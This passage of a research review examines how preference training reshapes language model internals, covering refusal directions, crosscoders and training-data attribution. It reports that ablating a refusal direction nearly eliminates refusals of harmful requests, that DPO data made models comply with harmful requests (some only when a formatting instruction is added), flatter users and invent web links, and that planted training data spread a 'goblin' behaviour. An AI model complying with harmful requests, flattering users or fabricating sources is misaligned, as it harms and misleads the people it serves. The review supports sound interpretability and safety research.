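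In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that produced a different kind of style. They also used UltraFeedback and Gemma-2 models, but didn't train an adapter. They counted how often each feature was active in chosen and rejected answers for prompts on different topics. As the model wrote, they turned down the features most associated with rejected answers, but only at tokens where those features were already active.

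They then looked at the 50 features most associated with chosen answers in the 9B model and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. GPT-5-mini, a language model, sorted these and 50 random features into four categories.

| Category | Chosen | Rejected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

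Discourse features respond to things like filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification. Features for structure were no more common than in the random sample, which Wedgwood and colleagues contrast with the results of Ferrao and colleagues. Only one of the 100 features was directly about safety. GPT-5-mini described it as responding to illegal or clearly harmful activities, and it had the second-strongest association with rejected answers. Before the researchers retrained the dictionary on preference data, the feature with the same number had a description about hedging and uncertainty. Either the retraining changed the feature or one of the descriptions is wrong.

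The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement about formatting. Wedgwood and colleagues edited the 9B model at layer 39 of 42, close to the output, while Ferrao and colleagues worked at layer 12. The two studies also used different starting models, dictionaries and category definitions. Wedgwood and colleagues' ranking sums associations over many kinds of prompts, which favours features that are common across them. A feature for a specific moral concept would rarely rank high, even if it determined the outcome on the few prompts where it was relevant.

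The models remained coherent under this method. The 9B model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.39 to 5.02, nearly matching DPO (5.05), although its AlpacaEval score fell slightly. Turning down existing features can therefore reproduce some of the benefit of preference training, at least as measured by automated judges, which may be biased toward a certain conversational style.

### Style and content in reward models

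Fully trained reward models also use formatting features, so the adapter's unusual design may not explain its reliance on formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then remove the markup without changing the words. They picked the 10 sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup, then set them to zero in six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

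RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When both answers had the same formatting, the unmodified reward models preferred the correct one 74% of the time on average. When only the incorrect answer was well formatted, accuracy fell to 46%. Setting the 10 features to zero raised accuracy on these pairs by 7.3 points. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points where the correct answer had the better formatting, and by only 1.0 point where the formatting was equal.

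Formatting and content both affect the reward, and the two can be partly separated. Accuracy on safety questions was about 92% before the change and 91% after it, so these reward models weren't using the 10 features to recognise unsafe answers. The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so this is also evidence that reward models reuse formatting representations from pretraining.

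Most of the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found were in layers 1 to 3. They searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reconstructed later ones poorly, so more abstract style features could exist in later layers. Automatic descriptions of features can also mislead. One feature was active on the asterisks that mark bold text, but a language model had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". A sorter given only this description could easily have missed that the feature was about formatting.

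Ferrao and colleagues trained on answers ranked by a reward model, so the labels may already have contained a preference for formatting. Human labels might contain it too, since *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that people also tend to prefer bold text and lists.

### A general rule about presentation

A model could learn a general rule about style, although style is often treated as the opposite of a general rule. In a controlled experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections with bold headings and the rejected one had two. Before this training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections per answer on new prompts.

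| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three sections, as in its examples. DPO moved it further in the direction that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones, far beyond anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned something other than the content of the preferred answers, and this carried over to new prompts.

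Whether this is a rule depends on what the model learned to increase. It clearly hadn't learned a principle of good presentation, since no reader wants 81 headings in one answer. It may have strengthened an existing feature for headings, or only become more likely to write asterisks, which mark bold headings in Markdown. Either change would produce the same result in Geng and colleagues' study, which counted only bold sections. A better test would be to have the trained model write in HTML, which marks bold text with different symbols, and count the headings. The model should still use far too many if it had learned to prefer headings, but about as many as before training if it had learned only to write asterisks.

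## What differs inside base and chat models

If preference training teaches a model a new general rule, the trained model should contain something that its base model lacks. The most direct way to look for it is to run a chat model and its base model on the same text and list the internal differences. But most chat models have also been through SFT, so a difference may come from SFT rather than preference training.

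### How an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues found that the original crosscoder's penalty on length can make a feature the base model already had look new in the chat model. This can happen in two ways, one of which is that the penalty shrinks a weak base direction to zero.

Suppose a concept has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. For each model, the crosscoder learns the length d that minimises the squared error plus a penalty of, say, 0.3d. For the chat model, it minimises (1 − d)² + 0.3d, which gives d = 0.85. For the base model, it minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.3d, which gives d = 0 because any positive length would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. The feature then scores 1 on the scale from base-only (0) to chat-only (1).

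The second error arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept has a strength of 2 and a length of 1 in both models, the penalty for a shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for a base-only copy and a chat-only copy is also 2 + 2 = 4, so the crosscoder can split the concept without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. The models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts, as the reuse view predicts.

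To catch both errors, the researchers calculated the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits each model's hidden states where the feature is active. They then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. If a feature is active on 100 tokens and the base model represents the same concept at full strength on 40 of them, the ratio is 0.4. They calculated this ratio for the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder rebuilds, which reveals split features, and for the part it misses, which reveals shrunken ones.

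### The features that survived

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, using crosscoders with 73,728 features. The original type of crosscoder classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but 67% of them had a ratio above 0.6, which means the base model largely had them too. The corrected type drops the penalty and keeps an average of 100 features per token, so splitting a concept into two features uses two of those places instead of one. It found 134 chat-only features, and only one had a ratio above 0.6.

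The count of 134 depends on the length cut-off. Counting by ratio instead gives 301 features below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4, and even the larger count is only 1.3% of the dictionary.

Many of these features respond to things that matter in a conversation. One is active when the user says something false, another when the user asks about the model's own feelings or experiences, and others when the user wants a summary or leaves out necessary information. Several are related to refusals. One of these is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on "Why are men so evil?" Another is active on that question and on a remark about disliking French people, but not on the bomb request. The question and the remark share almost no words, so this feature probably responds to stereotyping and not to particular words.

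The researchers also asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with each of these two features. With the first, it said it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions, and with the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to discuss cheese-making anyway. The features therefore affect what the model writes, and each produces a different kind of refusal.

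It is harder to tell whether these concepts are new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in new contexts. For example, a base model might represent falsehood while reading a quiz but not while reading a user's message. If chat training makes the same concept active on user messages, its ratio there will be close to zero, and it will look new.

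The corrected crosscoder found fewer chat-only features in the Llama models (97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 in Llama 3.2 1B). It found none when the researchers compared a reasoning model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, or a chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. These zeros may partly reflect the corrected crosscoder's remaining bias towards shared features. In an example from the paper, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Selecting features separately for each model produced more chat-only features, but more of these were split copies.

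Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) show in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this bias can hide real changes. They studied models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours, such as believing a false fact or concealing a secret word. They added a loss term that rewards a crosscoder for predicting the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states. The new crosscoder found features that could strengthen or weaken the behaviours, while existing crosscoders failed to recover features with a comparable effect.

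### The markers around each turn

The input to a chat model includes template tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on these tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by building hybrids of the two models. They took the base model's hidden states at layer 13, changed them in various ways, and ran them through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Across tokens 2 to 10 of the answers, where the two models differ most, applying the crosscoder's entire feature dictionary closed 78% of the gap. The 1,588 features that scored highest on the chat-only scale closed 50%, and the next 1,588 closed only 6%.

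Copying the chat model's hidden states at the template tokens alone worked at least as well as adding those top 1,588 features. By the last template token before an answer, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't written anything, so this is a natural place to store a judgement about how to respond. The token is the same in every conversation, so a feature that is active there after only some requests must depend on the earlier text, though it could depend on particular words in it.

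The test uses the chat model's later layers throughout, so it can't measure changes made there. Over full answers, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered slightly more than the part it captured. Features on template tokens are the most likely to look new when they aren't, because a base model has probably seen few conversations marked up this way. Many of these features probably formed before any preference training, since SFT normally teaches the chat format first.

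### Facts and truthfulness

Activation patching and probes can show whether a concept from the base model still works in the chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first looked for stored facts by giving a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replacing one hidden state with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that layer and token position carried relevant information.

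In the Llama models, the resulting maps for the base and chat versions had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. These correlations may overstate the similarity, because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, and the maps could correlate just because they have zeros in the same places. At individual positions, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in both models the positions that mattered were the subject, the object and the last token.

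Patching from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of facts still work after post-training, and that the chat model has also developed new ones. The failures are among the few results in their study that suggest post-training added something new, but they could also mean that it put old knowledge into a format the base model's later layers can't use.

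They found the truthfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state on false statements from the average on true ones. A probe using the base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as a probe using the chat model's own direction. On statements about cities, for example, accuracy was 95.9% with the base model's direction and 94.7% with the chat model's. Across six topics and two fine-tuned Llama models, the base model's probe did slightly better in 8 of 12 comparisons. Each test used a topic missing from the probe's training data.

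Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also moved the fine-tuned models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as their own directions did. This is strong evidence that a direction from pretraining remains usable after post-training.

It is less clear that the direction represents truth. Every prompt contained four examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the researchers measured the hidden state just before the model gave its own label. The direction might therefore represent only that the model is about to write "TRUE", and such a direction would also transfer between topics and models. Testing the same direction on models that answer in ordinary sentences would help rule this out. Even if the direction does represent truth, it would show only that the chat model can tell true statements from false ones, not that it prefers to say true things.

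### The refusal direction

The results for refusals were different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it while the model processed other harmful requests, and added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table shows how often the Llama 3.1 8B models refused, counting an answer as a refusal if it started with a phrase such as "I can't".

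| | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | | | |
| No change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| SFT direction removed | | | 36% |
| Base direction removed | | 99% | 95% |
| **Harmless requests** | | | |
| No change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| SFT direction added | | | 98% |
| Base direction added | | 85% | 8% |

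The base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two and hardly affected the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the base direction still affected the SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the direction was added. The base model itself refused 59% of them under the same change, so it already had a way to turn this signal into a refusal.

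Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model, according to Du and colleagues. This suggests that the ability to refuse was present before chat training. The training may have changed which existing internal signal triggers a refusal.

Two refusal directions with a low cosine similarity can still have much the same effect, because a model can have several directions that produce refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along different refusal-related directions controls refusal in much the same way, with many specialised features accounting for differences in style. Random error is probably not the cause of the low similarity, since *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) estimated refusal directions repeatedly in three families of models and found that the estimates for each model were generally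 very similar.

The SFT model comes from the separate Tulu project, which fine-tuned the same base model on its own data. Because it is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, the differences between the SFT and Instruct columns don't isolate the effect of preference training. The separate origin also makes it more striking that a direction from the SFT model, which had no preference training, caused refusals on 98% of harmless requests in a model that other developers had trained.

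### A learned response to unsafe inputs

Whether a request is harmful can depend on a combination of words. Designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language with this property to study what safety training changes. Each input had two task symbols, which stood for verbs like "design", and 15 to 25 text symbols, which stood for the object. Of the ten task symbols in the safety training data, two were always safe, two were always unsafe, and six were safe with one kind of text and unsafe with another.

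The researchers taught a model with about 3 million parameters to do the tasks. They then trained copies to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" symbol, which stands for a stock refusal. They used SFT, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning here means raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one without using DPO's loss function. All versions were at least 98.6% accurate on new safe inputs and at least 99.6% accurate on new unsafe ones.

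A weighted word list could produce this result, although no single trigger symbol could. Suppose the list assigns −2 to each always-safe task, +2 to each always-unsafe task and 0 to the other six tasks, then adds 1 for one kind of text and subtracts 1 for the other. Every unsafe input then has a positive total and every safe input has a negative one. High accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything more abstract than such a list.

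To see how the model did it, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights from the new ones in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers. The difference worked much like the rank-one update described earlier, u × (a · h), but with a few directions instead of one. Hidden states of unsafe inputs pointed strongly along the update's input directions, while the update had almost no effect on safe inputs. Adding more or less of the update to the old weights mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs.

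The safety updates' output mostly pointed in directions that the old weight matrix could not produce. That matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions, and even a random update would have about three quarters of its squared length outside them. But the safety updates lay further outside than updates from ordinary fine-tuning, so safety training probably did add a new kind of output.

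The category of unsafe inputs was probably new to this model too, because nothing in its earlier training marked inputs as safe or unsafe. The model had to build the category from the tasks and text it had already learned. Real language models are trained on a lot of text about harm before fine-tuning, so a model trained on the artificial language is more likely to learn something new during fine-tuning than a real one.

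Jain and colleagues found that safety training separated the hidden states of safe and unsafe inputs into clusters, both in their artificial-language experiments and when they compared two Llama base models with their chat versions. In the artificial language, some of this separation was to be expected, because every unsafe input had the same answer and the measurements included positions within the answers.

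The researchers also tested whether the safety training carried over to two task symbols that they had left out of the safety data, each with exactly the same meaning as one of the other ten. With all three methods, it mostly failed to carry over to unsafe inputs containing these symbols. The hidden states of these inputs resembled those of safe inputs, so the update from training hardly affected them.

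This counts against a general rule based on meaning. It fits word-level change, but also reuse if the small model had never learned to represent the two synonyms alike. Large language models are trained on far more text and probably represent synonyms more similarly, so they may do better.

### Political neutrality in Llama 3.1

Chat models also tend to avoid taking sides in politics. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta post-trained with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Tam used a probe on the Instruct model, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets. Its AUC was 0.935 at layer 18. A positive score along the probe's direction means a text resembles Republican tweets.

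Tam then gave the base and Instruct models the openings of 84 sentences, most of them about politics. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. Their answers also differed. For "The Heritage Foundation promotes…", the base model wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described the organization and listed its positions.

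Tam concludes that alignment training compresses the political signal but leaves the underlying direction in place. The probe clearly shows that the direction exists in the Instruct model. The evidence for the base model is weaker, because Tam did not train a separate probe on it and warns against interpreting its scores as political. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation is 1.253, about 16 times the average of 0.080 for Republican tweets, so something other than political content probably contributes to scores like this.

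The chat format could also explain some of the compression. The Instruct model's answers often restart the sentence, which suggests that Tam used template tokens. If so, and if Tam measured the hidden state at the last token, that token would be the same marker on every prompt in the Instruct model but a different word each time in the base model. That alone could make the Instruct model's scores more alike, and it could help explain why its hidden states used only 244 different autoencoder features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. Measuring the spread along directions unrelated to politics would show how much of the effect is specific to politics.

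Tam also identified five autoencoder features for partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden and advocacy of progressive laws. On these 84 prompts, the features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. When Tam added two of them to the models' hidden states, the base model's answers became more partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced.

Tam interprets this to mean that training cut the causal link between political features and the output. But in Tam's earlier work on the Instruct model, amplifying the full political direction changed the model's answers and sometimes reversed its stance, so the link seems weaker or harder to activate rather than completely cut. Either way, the result resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses toxic directions without removing them.

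The Instruct model's neutrality may extend beyond politics. Asked about the best way to cook a steak, the base model recommends a method, while the Instruct model says that it is "a matter of personal preference" and lists several. Tam treats this prompt as a non-political control, but the Instruct model answers it much as it does questions about abortion. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most to its political score was one for formal, structured writing. Training may therefore have taught the model to present several options on any subject, including politics.

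### What the rankings add

Tam attributes the difference between the two Llama models to preference-based alignment, but SFT also contributed to it. Rankings can also influence rejection sampling, because developers often use a reward model to choose which sampled answers to train on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the neutrality came from DPO.

In their experiments with an artificial language, Jain and colleagues started SFT and DPO from the same model, so the effects of the two methods can be compared directly. Both produced an update that responded mainly to unsafe inputs, but DPO's was stronger and more selective. Unlearning also separated safe from unsafe inputs more clearly than SFT did. DPO's advantage may therefore come from showing the model bad answers to avoid, which unlearning also does, rather than from DPO's specific formula.

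In real models, the best evidence comes from successive checkpoints of one model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed OLMo from the base model through SFT, DPO and later reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused, and its estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model had a working refusal direction that was closely aligned with the one in the final model. Interventions on this direction had a substantially larger effect after DPO than after SFT. This suggests that DPO mostly strengthened a direction SFT had already established, or made the model rely on it more. However, the stages also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rankings.

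SFT models that behave alike can still respond differently to the same preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Their refusal rates were similar after SFT but diverged after DPO with the same recipe. The version with safety-related pretraining refused harmful requests most consistently. Some of DPO's apparent effect may therefore depend on concepts or associations from pretraining that the SFT model's behaviour doesn't reveal.

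## Predicting what DPO will teach from its data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a trained model and looked for what had changed. They can also start with the preference pairs, predict how a model will change, and then train it to check. Tests of such predictions have shown that a single dataset can change one behaviour almost everywhere and another only on one unusual kind of question.

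### What people's rankings contain

A preference pair can only teach a model about qualities that differ between the two answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven public datasets for these qualities without deciding in advance what to look for. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. They used a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset on the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active on any one pair. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

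These features alone predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same task. The paper reports that the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. A short list of qualities that can be described in words therefore accounts for most of a reward model's ability to predict these choices.

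The preferences recorded in these datasets often conflict. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone. Raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, disliked informality, and this was the largest effect measured in that dataset. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may train a model on conflicting preferences about the same behaviour.

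A feature can also predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked.

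Because the DPO loss doesn't include people's reasons, a model trained on such pairs could learn to favour relevance, to avoid sustainability, or a bit of both. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Selective Tie Learning*, using a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same correlation. Adding ties does help, such as two equally relevant answers of which only one mentions sustainability, with each labelled the winner equally often.

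Changing the labels can help too. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's data, and it picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a test where guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The retrained model scored 46.2% on safety and about the same as before on everything else. The feature had therefore identified pairs that affected what the reward model learned.

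### How Goodfire predicts the effects of DPO

Movva and colleagues' features describe the data, but a language model may represent the same text differently. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used features from the model they were about to train. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has a commercial interest in the results because it is building these techniques into Silico, a product for people who train models.

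Their main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 published with its Olmo 3 models. They first put Llama-3.1-8B through SFT, then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its hidden states. (The main text says they used layer 24 and the appendix says layer 20.) Features that tended to be active on the same texts went into groups, of which there were 814. For each pair of answers and each group, they calculated

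score = (number of features active on the chosen answer − number active on the rejected answer) ÷ number of features in the group

A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of an answer's tokens. Suppose a group contains ten refusal-related features. If the chosen answer complies and activates one of them, and the rejected answer refuses and activates seven, the score is (1 − 7) ÷ 10 = −0.6.

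The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics and compared each topic's average score with the average elsewhere. If the refusal group averages −0.25 on requests for crime stories and −0.05 on everything else, the difference of −0.20 suggests that DPO will reduce refusals of such requests in particular. They based the topics on features active in either answer, regardless of which one people preferred, because otherwise they would have grouped pairs by the difference they wanted to measure. They kept only the effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

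They then ran DPO and had both the pre-DPO and post-DPO models answer prompts from Dolci. Across the groups of features, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9).

A second version of the method starts from the prompts and compares chosen and rejected answers within groups of similar prompts, such as those about physics. Its predictions were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected this, because each group often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

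An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it depends mostly on the feature groups that change most. Suppose the method exactly predicts changes of +10 and −10 in two groups, but predicts no change in 98 others that each change by 0.5 in one direction or the other. R² is still 0.89. The method could therefore score about 0.9 while predicting a few large changes well, perhaps in formatting and refusals, and many small ones poorly. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result can't show how the model behaves on subjects that Dolci doesn't cover.

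### Effects that spread widely

One large predicted change was a fall in refusals. Dolci contains pairs in which a user asks for dangerous or illegal help, often as part of a fictional story, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one declines. Bhalla and colleagues found that four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests more often on standard safety tests after DPO. They trained the largest model on the Tulu 3 preference data instead of Dolci. Ai2 (2026) describes the same regression in its own account of the work and says that Goodfire traced part of it to pairs whose chosen answer complies with a harmful request.

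The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, so DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general. Less use of an existing refusal mechanism would explain this better than a new principle about which harmful requests are acceptable.

DPO on Dolci also increased the use of bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. When the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one of these, the others usually became less common too. This could mean the model learned a single preference for decorated text, but the tools were also imprecise. For example, a probe trained to find bold text responded to formatting in general, so removing what it found also removed other kinds of formatting from the training data. Methods based on autoencoder features had fewer side effects.

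In one experiment, the researchers planted mentions of goblins in the training data. They rewrote the SFT answers for 5% of prompts to mention goblins, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they wrote new pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

This isn't entirely due to DPO, because SFT had already taught the model to mention goblins. The researchers altered both stages because they think DPO can hardly teach a behaviour that the SFT model almost never shows, at least without damaging the model's other abilities. That fits the formula for the ideal result of preference training, which rescales the probabilities of answers the model could already have written.

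The paper uses the goblin experiment to test whether researchers can suppress a behaviour they already know about. The researchers computed a goblin direction from purpose-made examples and used it during training, which greatly reduced mentions of goblins. In its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire also counts the experiment as evidence that its method can find such problems. In any case, planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted a behaviour in models using several training methods and found that how easily interpretability tools could detect it depended on both the training method and how the researchers generated the data.

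### Effects confined to one kind of request

Starting from the prompts revealed much stranger changes. After DPO, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, where the SFT model had answered neutrally. When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, it gave many more web links, almost all of them invented. It also began enthusiastically writing fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a behavior few people would have thought to test for.

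The researchers then trained new models while trying to prevent each change. One of their methods, reward shaping, subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward. In DPO, this amounts to adding a term to the margin inside the loss:

margin = usual DPO margin + λ × [concept's score on the chosen answer − its score on the rejected answer]

The usual margin is zero at the start of training, which gives a pair a weight of 0.5. If the chosen answer shows much more of the unwanted concept, so that the added term is 2, the weight drops to 0.12 and the pair pushes the model about a quarter as hard.

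| Behaviour | Where it appeared | Result of trying to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Standard safety tests | Reward shaping increased refusals fairly consistently across models and kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy |
| Mentioning goblins (planted) | About half of answers to unrelated questions | Large reduction |
| Inventing web links | Mainly requests for resources on sensitive subjects | Partial but statistically significant reduction |
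| Flattering the user | Pseudo-profound physics questions | Smaller reduction, not statistically significant |
| Writing questionable fan fiction | Requests for that kind of story | Smaller reduction, not statistically significant |

The flattery may be less narrow than it looks. The model scored about the same on general tests of sycophancy before and after DPO, but its scores started high, which left less room for an increase. The researchers also wrote their physics prompts to resemble the training examples. They don't report results for pseudo-profound questions about economics or biology, so how far the flattery extends is unknown.

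The fan fiction case shows how hard it can be to trace a behaviour to one set of examples. When the researchers removed the matching stories from the DPO data, training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar stories. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that other, related DPO pairs strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned.

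### Tracing one behaviour to its examples

Harmful compliance can also be limited to certain prompts. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found this in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from Ai2. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them when they stood alone, but often complied when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Adding the word limit to one request to spread false information about a business competitor raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

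To find the training pairs responsible for the DPO model's harmful answers, the researchers took the SFT model's average hidden state on those answers and subtracted its average on its own refusals. For each training pair, they then subtracted the SFT model's hidden state on the rejected answer from its hidden state on the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this direction matched the first. In most of the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request, often one with detailed instructions about tone and format.

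Retraining confirmed that these pairs mattered. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing all pairs with answers from four of the 20 language models that had written the data.

When the researchers added their direction to the SFT model's hidden states, the model complied with more harmful requests, but again only if the request came with a formatting instruction. The direction could therefore already produce this conditional behaviour before DPO, which is good evidence that DPO reused it. The dependence on formatting also counts against the idea that the model had simply learned to comply with any harmful request.

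The lowest-ranked pairs in the dataset taught the opposite. Their requests were similar, but the chosen answers refused. A ranking like this can identify influential examples, but it doesn't explain why one set prevailed over the other. Filtering may also work less well elsewhere. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar attempt with SFT. Researchers removed the highest-scoring examples for several behaviours from a set of 25,000 and retrained an OLMo model.

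### 265 values in Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (July 2026) used a broader test, measuring how strongly Olmo-3-7B expressed 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, at each stage of its training. The test has 43,960 questions, each of which forces an implicit choice between two values, such as luxury and caution. A language model judged which value each answer expressed more strongly, and the researchers turned these judgments into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use.

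The ranking changed most during the final round of SFT and during DPO. It changed little during the reinforcement learning that followed, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. Because these researchers used a different test from Goodfire's, their result adds support to the claim that preference training on Dolci weakens refusals.

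They then tried to predict the changes from the DPO data and the SFT model alone:

predicted change in a value = average over pairs of (hidden state on chosen answer − hidden state on rejected answer) · direction for that value

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels on the same work, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings match, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

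The 265 values aren't separate, which makes predicting them this well less remarkable. Many of the test's model answers express a value by refusing the request, so a model that refuses less will seem to lose dozens of values together. On a new test that the researchers wrote without refusals, the safety-related values still moved together to some extent. The directions for the values also had a large shared component that ran from safe to unsafe, and a second component ran from emotion to logic. The method may therefore succeed mainly by predicting one or two general changes. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

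The value rankings describe a model only roughly. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which developed the approach, reports that a model's ranking can predict its choices in new comparisons with 62% to 88% accuracy, depending on the model.

Predictions from 1% of the data were about as good as those from all of it, which suggests that the signal behind the large changes is spread throughout the dataset. But an average over such a sample could not reveal an effect that comes from a small group of pairs, such as the physics flattery. One percent of Dolci is about 2,600 pairs, which would include only two or three from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data.

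In another case the method predicted the wrong direction. The researchers trained the SFT model with DPO on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, where the chosen answer is usually the safer one, but the model became less safe. They attribute this to even the chosen answers being much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. The effect of a preference pair therefore depends on both the difference between the answers and the model's starting point.

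Reversing the labels in a sample of about 16,000 Dolci pairs led to a similar conclusion. The model's values changed only modestly with the original labels but shifted more strongly towards safety when the labels were swapped. The same differences between answers had a larger effect when they reinforced what SFT had already taught.

### Why one dataset has wide and narrow effects

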